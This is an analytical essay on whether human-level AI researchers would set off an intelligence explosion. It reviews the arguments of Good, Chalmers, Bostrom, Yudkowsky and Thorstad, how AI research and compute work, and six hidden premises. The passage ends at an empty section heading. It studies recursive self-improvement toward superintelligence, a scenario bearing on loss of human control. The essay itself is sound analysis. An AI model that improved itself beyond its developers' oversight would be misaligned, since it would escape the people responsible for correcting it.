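# If human researchers can improve AI, will a human-level AI improve it faster? The argument for rapid capability gain and its hidden assumptions

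## What is the argument, and how is AI research done?

The argument for rapid capability gain starts with how AI research is done now. People improve AI by thinking, writing code and running experiments, so an AI as good as they are at this work could improve AI too. Because it would be software, its owners could make it think faster than a person, run many copies at once, and replace it with a better version whenever its research produced one. According to the argument, progress in AI would then speed up sharply. The statistician I. J. Good published a version of this argument in 1965, and it underlies many current forecasts that AI will go quickly from human level to far beyond human ability.

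In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that add to it again. One reason to think the effect could be large is that AI progress would probably slow a great deal with a tenth of today's researchers, or with researchers ten times slower. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors worry most about a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone. A laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

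Loops of this kind already exist. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. The new element would be the AI's share of the work. As that share grows, each improvement in AI speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. The limit is full automation, where AI does every step of AI research and progress no longer needs people.

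For the argument to work, a human-level AI researcher must be an AI that can do all the work of a skilled human AI researcher at similar or lower cost, which is a stronger condition than doing many research tasks well. "Speed up sharply" is also imprecise. It could mean only that AI makes AI progress faster for a time, as a better microscope might do for biology. The stronger reading, which someone could reject while accepting the first, is that the speed-up sustains itself without more people or chips and soon yields AI far above human ability in general.

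AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) puts the share at Anthropic at more than 80%. The laboratories also say they want to automate their research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that the automated researcher would set its own research questions. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, puts building this researcher first among the company's three priorities. Startups have formed to pursue the same goal, and one, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $500 million for it. None of these companies has achieved it yet. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and Anthropic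 describes an AI that designs its own successor as possible but not inevitable.

### From an idea to a deployed model

Much AI research is routine engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark describes the usual process as taking a system that works, scaling up some part of it, seeing what breaks, finding the engineering fix, and scaling it again. Ideas that change the field come years apart. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Pachocki calls the study of these systems largely an experimental science, in which even the biggest training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them.

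Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if it were trained on the hardest documents last. So far she has used almost no resources. To test the idea, she trains two small models that differ only in the order of their training text, and compares how well each predicts text that neither has seen. If the model trained on the hardest documents last does better, she has a promising result at a small scale.

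No one would risk a large training run on her method yet, because the size of an improvement can depend on scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains with a lot of computing power and rather small ones with little. So she repeats the comparison with larger and larger models and checks whether the advantage grows, holds or disappears. Laboratories often call such tests "derisking runs". They are expensive because the only sure way to learn how a method performs at scale is to train models closer to that scale, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

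If the idea survives, engineers combine it with other successful changes in a core training run. The run begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. This repeats an enormous number of times. A frontier run can take three months or more, and staff watch it throughout for faulty hardware, bugs and signs that learning has gone wrong.

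Pretraining produces a model that knows a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant or a researcher. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it on examples of good answers and on judgements of its own answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This is simplest with a verifiable reward, a training signal based on something a computer can check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests.

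The team then evaluates the model, though in practice evaluation goes on throughout the process. They measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The laboratory then deploys the model to customers and to its own staff. The staff use it to work on its successor, which completes the feedback loop in the argument.

The work is less orderly than this sequence suggests. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to list everything that frontier AI research involves. It considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because jobs such as writing code for experiments turn up at every stage. It instead sorted more than sixty tasks into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate). The list matters for the argument because the steps depend on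 one another. A brilliant design is little use if the test code has a bug or nobody can get the change into the core training run. OpenAI likewise says that a failure anywhere in its own process can hold up the whole loop.

### What people, compute and data contribute

Anthropic broadly divides the work people do in this process into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). A human-level AI researcher would have to do both.

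Data is what the model learns from. For a long time, it consisted of text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and coding, developers now rely more on synthetic data, which models generate, and on exercises with verifiable rewards.

The third input is compute, or computing power, which has three uses. Training compute builds a model. Inference compute runs the trained model, whether for a customer or for a researcher who wants help writing an experiment. Experimental compute tests research ideas, such as reordering the documents in the example above.

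Public discussion tends to focus on the final training run, which produces the released model, so the experiments are easy to overlook. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to final runs. It was 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide margins. They also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher. Even so, most of the money went to something other than training the released models.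 Total development compute can also rise when the final run's compute falls. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 likely took more compute overall.

People disagree about how much each input has contributed to past progress. Pachocki mostly credits compute, and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers made while working towards larger computers. An AI doing research would add a lot of thinking, but no extra chips until someone built them, so the argument depends heavily on how much more thinking can achieve with existing chips.

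Above all, it can raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 30,000 chips for three months, or 90,000 chip-months. If someone then finds a method that gets the same result with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Without buying any more chips, the laboratory can now train an equally good model in one month, or in three months with only 10,000 chips. It can also use all 30,000 chips for three months to train a better model, about as good as the old method would have produced with 90,000 chips in the same time, if the gain holds at that scale.

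Chan and colleagues cite estimates that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that pace, a threefold gain takes around seven months. Running a model, called inference, can also take less compute. If engineers cut the compute each copy needs to a third, three copies can run on the hardware that used to run one. Some work makes both training and inference more efficient, such as improving kernels, the low-level code that fits a model's operations to the chip.

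### Three meanings of "faster"

An AI could be a faster researcher than a person in at least three ways. It could think more quickly, finishing in minutes work that takes a person an afternoon. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, says in Fortune that research speeds up as AI does more of it because AI works much faster than people.

Human-level AI could also be more numerous than human researchers. A million copies could get through a lot of work even if none of them were fast. Assuming that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

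Or the AI could have better ideas. Even a single researcher working at ordinary speed can get further in a year by choosing the right experiments and skipping the useless ones. A huge number of mediocre researchers might not match one genius.

In the test of reordered documents, faster thinking, more researchers and better judgement would help in very different ways. An AI that thinks ten times as quickly would design the test and analyse the results in a fraction of the time, but it would wait as long as anyone else for the training run in between. Ten ordinary AI researchers could try ten different orderings at once, if they had chips for ten sets of models. An AI with better judgement might see at the outset that the order of the documents hardly matters, and never run the test.

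The short form of the argument shifts between these meanings. Saying that the AI "runs faster" is about thinking speed, and saying that its owners can copy it is about numbers. Saying that they can improve it could mean any of the three. The conclusion is about how soon the next, better AI arrives, which is different from all three. Evidence that an AI writes code in a tenth of the time does not show that it has good ideas, and neither coding speed nor the quality of its ideas directly measures the pace of AI progress.

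More careful versions of the argument have the same problem. Chan and colleagues' mathematical model uses a single number for the quality of AI software and assumes that the effective amount of research labour grows in proportion to it. This is straightforward for gains in inference efficiency, because if each copy needs half as much compute, twice as many copies can work. Gains in training efficiency are harder to fit in because they make the researchers more capable without adding more of them. The model therefore has to treat a gain in ability as an equivalent increase in their number. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable" and say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh efficiency against capability.

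People who study the question disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Research needs compute as well as labour, so doubling the researchers' speed should less than double the speed of progress. A note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, guesses that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling progress would take a speed-up of around five times in the work that people must do one step after another. The same post disputes an estimate by Anthropic that, on the post's reading, would put the figure nearer forty.

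## Which premises does the argument need, and how have its defenders stated them?

Good (1965) stated the classic form of the argument in two sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would soon be far less intelligent than their machines.

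Good's argument starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, including AI research. He assumes that AI will reach this point, which is well above the level of a human AI researcher. His earlier IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), required only a machine good enough for people to put it to work designing a better one. That is closer to the argument people make today, but it doesn't specify how good the machine must be.

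The logic also has a small gap. If a machine designs better than any human, it can design something better than humans can, but it does not immediately follow that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills the gap in *The Singularity*. Humans designed the first such machine, so a machine that can improve on anything humans design can improve on itself. The same reasoning applies to every successor.

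### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that if there is AI like that, superintelligence will follow soon afterwards. He describes superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

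Chalmers uses "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still doubt that AI will compress years of progress into months. He also adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or unwillingness.

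Chalmers's case for getting past human level depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He observes that ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer neuron by neuron has a similar problem, because once the copy is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. At this stage, the method only has to extend far enough to get past the best human.

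Getting from there to superintelligence requires a much stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if the thesis is true and one AI is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best system the other can design.

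Chalmers distinguishes this intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the designers get faster rather than cleverer. AI systems might design faster chips, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner, as the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Either explosion could happen without the other. AI might come to think a million times faster than a person without having better ideas, or each AI might be more intelligent than the last but take longer to design its successor. Chalmers mainly uses speed to support the "soon afterwards" in his last step, arguing that AI above human level would probably run on hardware much faster than a brain.

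### Why a better successor each time is not enough

Suppose that human ability is 100 on some scale, and that the first AI to pass it scores 101. It builds a successor that scores half a point higher, which builds one that scores a quarter of a point higher, and so on. The scores run 101, 101.5, 101.75, 101.875. Every AI in the series builds a better one, but none ever reaches 102.

Good's reasoning supports only the claim that each machine can build a better one, which is not enough for an explosion. The argument also needs a premise about the size of the gains. Chalmers himself discusses a case where a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if these improvements continued forever, they would never raise intelligence more than about 21% above its starting level.

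The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on these grounds. In a reply to his critics two years later, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers points out that his definitions had already ruled out shrinking gains, because each machine in his sequence must beat the previous one by at least some fixed amount. This is correct and makes the deduction valid, but it assumes the growth in a premise, so the argument depends on whether that premise is true. Chalmers agrees that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

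A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a good test of the argument. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The wording is almost exactly Good's, yet hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers offers some possible reasons. It is far from clear that we can train a superteacher at all, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the brain probably limits how far teaching can improve. A defender of the original argument has to show that AI research differs from teaching in these respects.

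Unlimited growth is not enough either. If successive generations gained 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, ability would eventually pass any level, but the first 10 points would take 12,367 generations. At three months a generation, about the length of a short frontier training run, that is roughly 3,000 years.

Whether gains are "proportionate" also depends on the scale. Suppose that successive AIs score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test, doubling each time. If we count the doublings instead, the same AIs score 1, 2, 3 and 4. On that scale the gains are 100%, 50% and 33%, so the proportionality thesis fails, although the AIs haven't changed. Chalmers therefore restricts his argument to scales that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. That is reasonable, but our intuitions about the intelligence of people don't help us much in judging how much more intelligent one superhuman AI is than another.

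### How large are the returns?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the question about growth into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two quantities change.

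To see how much depends on recalcitrance, suppose that an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence starts at level 1 and at first grows by 1 unit a year. Here are four possibilities.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance... | Level after one month | Level after five years |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | 1.09 | infinite after one year |
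| stays the same | 1.09 | 148 |
| rises in proportion | 1.08 | 6 |
| rises with the square of intelligence | 1.08 | 3.3 |

After a month, these systems are almost indistinguishable. After five years, one has long since passed the point where the mathematics no longer applies, while another has only slightly more than tripled. Early measurements of an AI improving itself might therefore be of very little use for telling which path it was on.

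Bostrom's argument for an explosion uses the assumption in the top row. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Bostrom's figures imply that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the assumption would have to fail before then. Bostrom calls the passage from human level to superintelligence a takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, he thinks the takeoff will probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months to years), though he does not rule out a slow one.

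*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats the question as one about the return on reinvestment. An AI puts thinking into making better AI, which can then do more or better thinking. Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the idea with a nuclear reactor, but stresses that he is not arguing by analogy. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

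In AI research, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces in the next round. If k is below 1, the gains shrink each round and their total is limited, but it can still be large. Starting from a gain of 1, the gains add up to 2 if k is 1/2 (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

One of the three outcomes Yudkowsky describes is an "intelligence fizzle", in which k is well below 1 because each equal step in performance takes exponentially more thinking. For example, if improvement is the base-10 logarithm of thinking, a million units of thinking produce 6 units of improvement. Adding those 6 units to the original million and trying again raises the return by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish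 only logarithmically more than one.

In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky's evidence is the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people used their discoveries to make more. AIs would join in as extra workers, and growth would speed up gradually. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but says Hanson has not confirmed it.

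In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short. People have reinvested their discoveries in farms, laboratories and computers, but they have never been able to enlarge their own brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than ours. He supports this with an argument from the evolution of the human brain.

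He does not claim he can calculate k. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, had worked out in advance which layer of uranium bricks would start a self-sustaining reaction, but nobody understands AI algorithms well enough to make a similar prediction.

### Six hidden premises

These authors between them raise most of what the short argument leaves out. The missing assumptions fit into six premises.

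1. **AI matches humans at all of the research.** Doing most of it is not enough, because whatever people still had to do would set the pace once AI had sped up everything else. Good gets this premise for free from his definition. Chalmers argues for human-level intelligence in general, partly on the grounds that evolution managed to produce it without any foresight.

2. **The methods that reach human level also lead past it.** This is Chalmers's extendible method. It would fail if, for instance, a method worked by imitating people and had nothing to learn from once it could do whatever they do.

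3. **Speed and copies turn into research output.** A million copies of a researcher are of little use if they all have the same idea, or if each has to wait for the others to finish.

4. **Discoveries do not get harder faster than the workforce grows.** The proportionality thesis is one way of stating this, and Bostrom's recalcitrance is another. If each improvement in AI provides 10% more research effort but the next improvement takes 20% more effort to find, progress slows down even as the workforce grows.

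5. **Compute and data do not hold research back.** Better ideas still need testing, and the chips to test them on do not multiply when the AI researchers do.

6. **No slow step limits the loop.** The first reactor shows how much this can matter. Its k was only 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Had the prompt neutrons alone given the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

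Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives another example of a slow step. He simulated researchers of varying intelligence working through a set of hypotheses. Intelligence affected which hypothesis they tested next, but not how long a test took. A perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took 1 unit, and in 902 when each took 100. The simulation doesn't show whether intelligence can shorten a test, because it assumes that it can't. If that assumption is right, the results show that good judgement helps little when tests are slow.

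Some of these premises are easy to miss even in careful versions of the argument. Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a possible defeater, and his conclusion only covers what happens absent defeaters. A lack of chips could therefore stop the explosion without making his conclusion false. He admits in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry, and that one could instead say a system short of resources never had the capacity. This classification makes no difference to a prediction of what will happen. Bostrom's formula includes such obstacles but doesn't separate them. His term "recalcitrance" covers everything that makes progress difficult, so it combines harder discoveries, scarce chips and long training runs into one number, although their remedies are quite different.

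I would not trust an estimate made by giving each premise a probability and multiplying, which would put six premises at 80% each at 26% overall, because the premises are not independent. An AI that could do all the research would presumably also be good at designing experiments that use fewer chips, so if premise 1 is true, premise 5 is more likely to be. The premises can also be partly true. For example, discoveries might get harder slowly enough for the loop to run for three years and then stop.

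### The modest and the strong conclusion

The modest conclusion, that AI speeds up AI progress for a time, needs only weak forms of premises 1 and 3. AI has to do enough of the research to save people a significant amount of work (premise 1), and some of that saving has to turn into results (premise 3). The conclusion still holds if harder discoveries, scarce compute and slow steps reduce the benefit without cancelling it. Premise 2 is unnecessary, because an AI that never got better than a competent human engineer could still speed up progress if it was cheap and many copies were running.

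The strong conclusion is that a self-sustaining speed-up will soon yield AI far above human ability in general. It needs all six premises to hold for as long as the process takes. Chalmers points out that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. How soon that happens depends on both the gain per generation and the length of each generation. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, it takes 49 generations at a 10% gain each, or seven if each generation doubles. At three months a generation, 49 generations would take about 12 years and seven would take less than two.

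The words "in general" make premise 2 more demanding, because an AI could become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at anything else. Chalmers leaves open how strongly different abilities are correlated. But he thinks an ability need not improve directly along with AI design, because a brilliant AI designer could set out to build another system that had it. That seems right for abilities that developers know how to train and test. I find it less convincing for something like political judgement, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was good.

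Speed might partly make up for the shortcomings of premise 2. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in the five years of the Manhattan Project. Even if its ideas were no better than theirs, he thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. The argument then relies on premises 3, 5 and 6 instead of premise 2, since the scientists at Los Alamos also had to wait for uranium.

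The modest conclusion could be true even if the strong one is false. AI could compress five years of progress into six months and then run out of easy discoveries. That would be an intelligence explosion, though not a self-sustaining one, and a k of 0.9 could produce something like it. So evidence for the modest conclusion is not necessarily evidence for the strong one, and refuting the strong conclusion does not show that the next few years will be uneventful.

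### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad, writing in *Philosophical Studies*, grants that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the claim that, as AI improves itself, its intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He argues that such growth is very unusual, so its defenders need very good evidence for it, and that good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances.

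He adds that one bottleneck can slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of the process can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Rapid growth also tends to run into physical limits and often levels off well before people expect. A 1960 model, for example, projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

Even steady exponential growth may not be explosive. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty. This is a fair warning, but a lot depends on the doubling time. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that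 training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a pace at which a roughly thousandfold increase takes less than four years. Efficiency is not the same as intelligence, though, and Thorstad would be right to ask how much intelligence those efficiency gains produce.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He says that a relatively small difference in their ability to design led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, so it cannot show whether returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer,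 so the example does not show that intelligence and design ability rise together. And Turing's machines could not design anything, as they would have had to for the loop to continue.

I think Thorstad is clearly right about this example. Chalmers makes other points, such as that designers can leap to a quite different design instead of improving a system by small steps. That is a reason to think progress will not get stuck, but we can't infer from it how large the gains will be.

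The dispute over Bostrom's argument is about why recalcitrance should fall. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort put into improving it stays roughly constant, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law plus progress in software. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Something that doubles at regular intervals grows faster the larger it gets. If the effort behind it stays constant, each unit of effort must be achieving more, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity. If recalcitrance keeps falling this way and the AI supplies the effort, the formula gives infinite intelligence in finite time.

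Thorstad denies both suppositions. The effort was not constant, because by one estimate keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Intelligence also did not grow in proportion to the chips. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Without these suppositions, the history of chips suggests that recalcitrance rises. This seems to me the most damaging part of the paper, because it shows that the evidence Bostrom chose supports the opposite conclusion.

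Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as the possibility that an AI could quickly absorb a huge library or move to much larger computers. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but thinks they would produce gains that soon run out. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum post, goes further and calls the arguments circular. It argues that the relevant measure of speed is the time between one version of the AI and the next, better one, even if an AI could read everything ever written in an afternoon.

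Bostrom suggests that AI might quickly cross the gap between a dim human and Einstein because that gap is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. The same post objects that a small gap could still take a long time to cross. One commenter gave a sensible partial defence of Bostrom, arguing that on any meaningful scale we would expect the size of a gap to have at least some relation to the time it takes to cross.

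Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker than it looks. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues finding that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers's problem about scales applies here too, because whether the gains are disappointing depends on whether you count rating points or odds, and neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

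Thorstad concedes that harder discoveries may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but he thinks they do threaten research that has to improve AI by many orders of magnitude. His position is compatible with the modest conclusion, and perhaps also with an acceleration that lasts for a few years. His arguments give good reason to think that growth will eventually level off, but they do not show that it will do so before AI far exceeds human ability.

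The best reply to Thorstad is that the growth can deserve attention even if no one has shown that it is likely, because its consequences would be enormous. Chalmers thinks even a 1% chance of an explosion to superintelligence within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it now. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a reason to start early, which is that a fast explosion would leave no time for the long deliberation and trial and error by which institutions normally learn.

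I find this convincing, but only as a reply about what to study. Thorstad could accept it without changing his mind about anything else, because he says nobody should now place substantial confidence in the hypothesis, and 1% is not substantial confidence. The disagreement matters in practice when precautions are expensive. Thorstad's example is a proposal to bind AI companies to share extreme windfall profits. He thinks it would be among the most urgent policies in the world if the hypothesis were right, and still important but much less urgent if growth were slower. To decide how urgently to act, a government would need to know whether the hypothesis had a probability nearer 1% or 50%, and that depends on evidence about the six premises.

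## What does it mean for an AI to match human researchers, and do current systems?

The first of the six premises, that AI matches humans at all of the research, is unclear about which humans. The human researchers who can improve AI are a large community. No single person could build a frontier model, because it takes many colleagues, chips and software made by other people, and decades of published results. But "human-level AI" makes most of us think of one person. So the short argument assumes that a machine that matches an individual can do what a community does.

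A single AI as good as an average researcher would give a laboratory one more average researcher. An AI as good as the best researcher might choose much better experiments, but it would still depend on everyone else's work. The argument therefore applies to human-level AI researchers only if many of them together can do what the research community does.

### Individuals and communities

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that the argument treats intelligence as the property of an individual brain, a "brain in jar" that could be made arbitrarily clever whatever its situation. In his view, intelligence is always part of a larger system. A human brain specialises in being human, and would probably be lost in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human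 intelligence. Most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. No individual has ever designed a mind better than their own, and Chollet thinks that if one is ever built, a civilisation will build it. On this view, an AI that matched one person would be no more likely than that person to start an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his institute, MIRI. He agrees that thinking depends on its surroundings, and says no major technical writer on the subject ever claimed otherwise. But he does not see what the word "individual" adds to Chollet's objection. In his view, if a mass of computing behaves coherently and pursues goals, it matters little whether we describe it as one agent or a hundred.

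He also thinks Chollet draws too much from the evidence about children. Human children have always grown up around other humans, so evolution never selected for a brain that could manage without them, but that doesn't mean nobody could design one. As for specialisation, some problems are much broader than others. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although neither evolved to do so.

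Yudkowsky's best example is Go. A talented person who had to reinvent the game alone would lose to a low-ranked professional, because human skill at Go belongs to a community, as Chollet says, and is stored in old games and other players. AlphaGo learned first from a large collection of those games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human.

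This shows that, at least in Go, a single system can replace knowledge that a community took centuries to accumulate. But Go is a very favourable case because its rules determine who has won, so the program gets a clear result for every game with almost no computation. There is no comparable test of whether a research problem deserves a year of work.

Yudkowsky's remark about the word "individual" has held up better. Unlike a child without a culture, a language model learns from much of what civilisation has written down, and its owners can run many copies of it. Chollet's point about lone brains therefore has little force against AI that runs as a community. His case still holds insofar as a research community is more than a large number of researchers. Its members specialise, disagree, check one another's results and defend unpopular approaches for years. Salvaggio pointed out in *Confronting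 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI agents currently run as multiple instances of the same training, which provides little diversity.

Robin Hanson had raised a related objection in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small contributions by many actors who trade with and copy one another, and that the few very large insights account for a small part of the total. He therefore expected AI to improve much as an economy does, with every project relying on tools and ideas from elsewhere.

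The small size of each contribution now looks like a reason to expect automation. Clark makes much the same observation about AI research, and concludes that AI might automate its own development without any radical ideas, by working through the small fixes one after another. The fact that contributions come from many different places is a more lasting obstacle. A laboratory with a million AI researchers might come up with many of the ideas it used to get from universities and rivals, but it would still buy its chips and electricity from the rest of the economy. Hanson's view is therefore a good reason to doubt that one project will leave all the others behind, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI progress will speed up, since that could happen across the whole industry at once.

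### Doing the tasks and doing the job

Take the researcher who suspected that a language model learns more if it is trained on the hardest documents last. Suppose she asks an AI to test this on two small models. The AI completes the task by writing the code, training both models and reporting that the new order works better.

But perhaps the text it used for the comparison was also difficult, and resembled what the winning model had been trained on most recently. Then the result might only mean that models do best on whatever they were trained on last. A good researcher would notice this and repeat the comparison with easier text. She would also have picked this idea over twenty others, and she would have to judge whether a small advantage justified a much more expensive test. Choosing problems, judging results and noticing mistakes may take only a few of a project's hours, but getting one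 of them wrong can waste the rest of those hours.

Anthropic describes the same difference in terms of seniority. New employees get a specific fault to fix, such as a broken export button. More experienced ones get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next. Anthropic says its model Claude can now work out the method when people supply the goal, but is still much weaker than people at choosing goals.

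There are several steps between delegating a task and an intelligence explosion, and discussions often skip some of them:

1. AI does tasks that people choose, specify and check.
2. AI completes most of those tasks without help.
3. AI does a researcher's whole job, including deciding which tasks to do.
4. AI research becomes fully automated.
5. That automation makes AI progress much faster.
6. The acceleration becomes an intelligence explosion.

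Evidence that AI has taken one step is not evidence that it will take the next. AI can also make progress somewhat faster long before it does everything human researchers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to estimate whether this speedup has happened.

In AI as Normal Technology's 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is about jobs in general rather than AI research, which could be automated sooner because the work is mostly digital. Narayanan also says we should take self-improving AI seriously, and accepts that it could make his own framework for thinking about AI obsolete.

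### How much research does AI complete?

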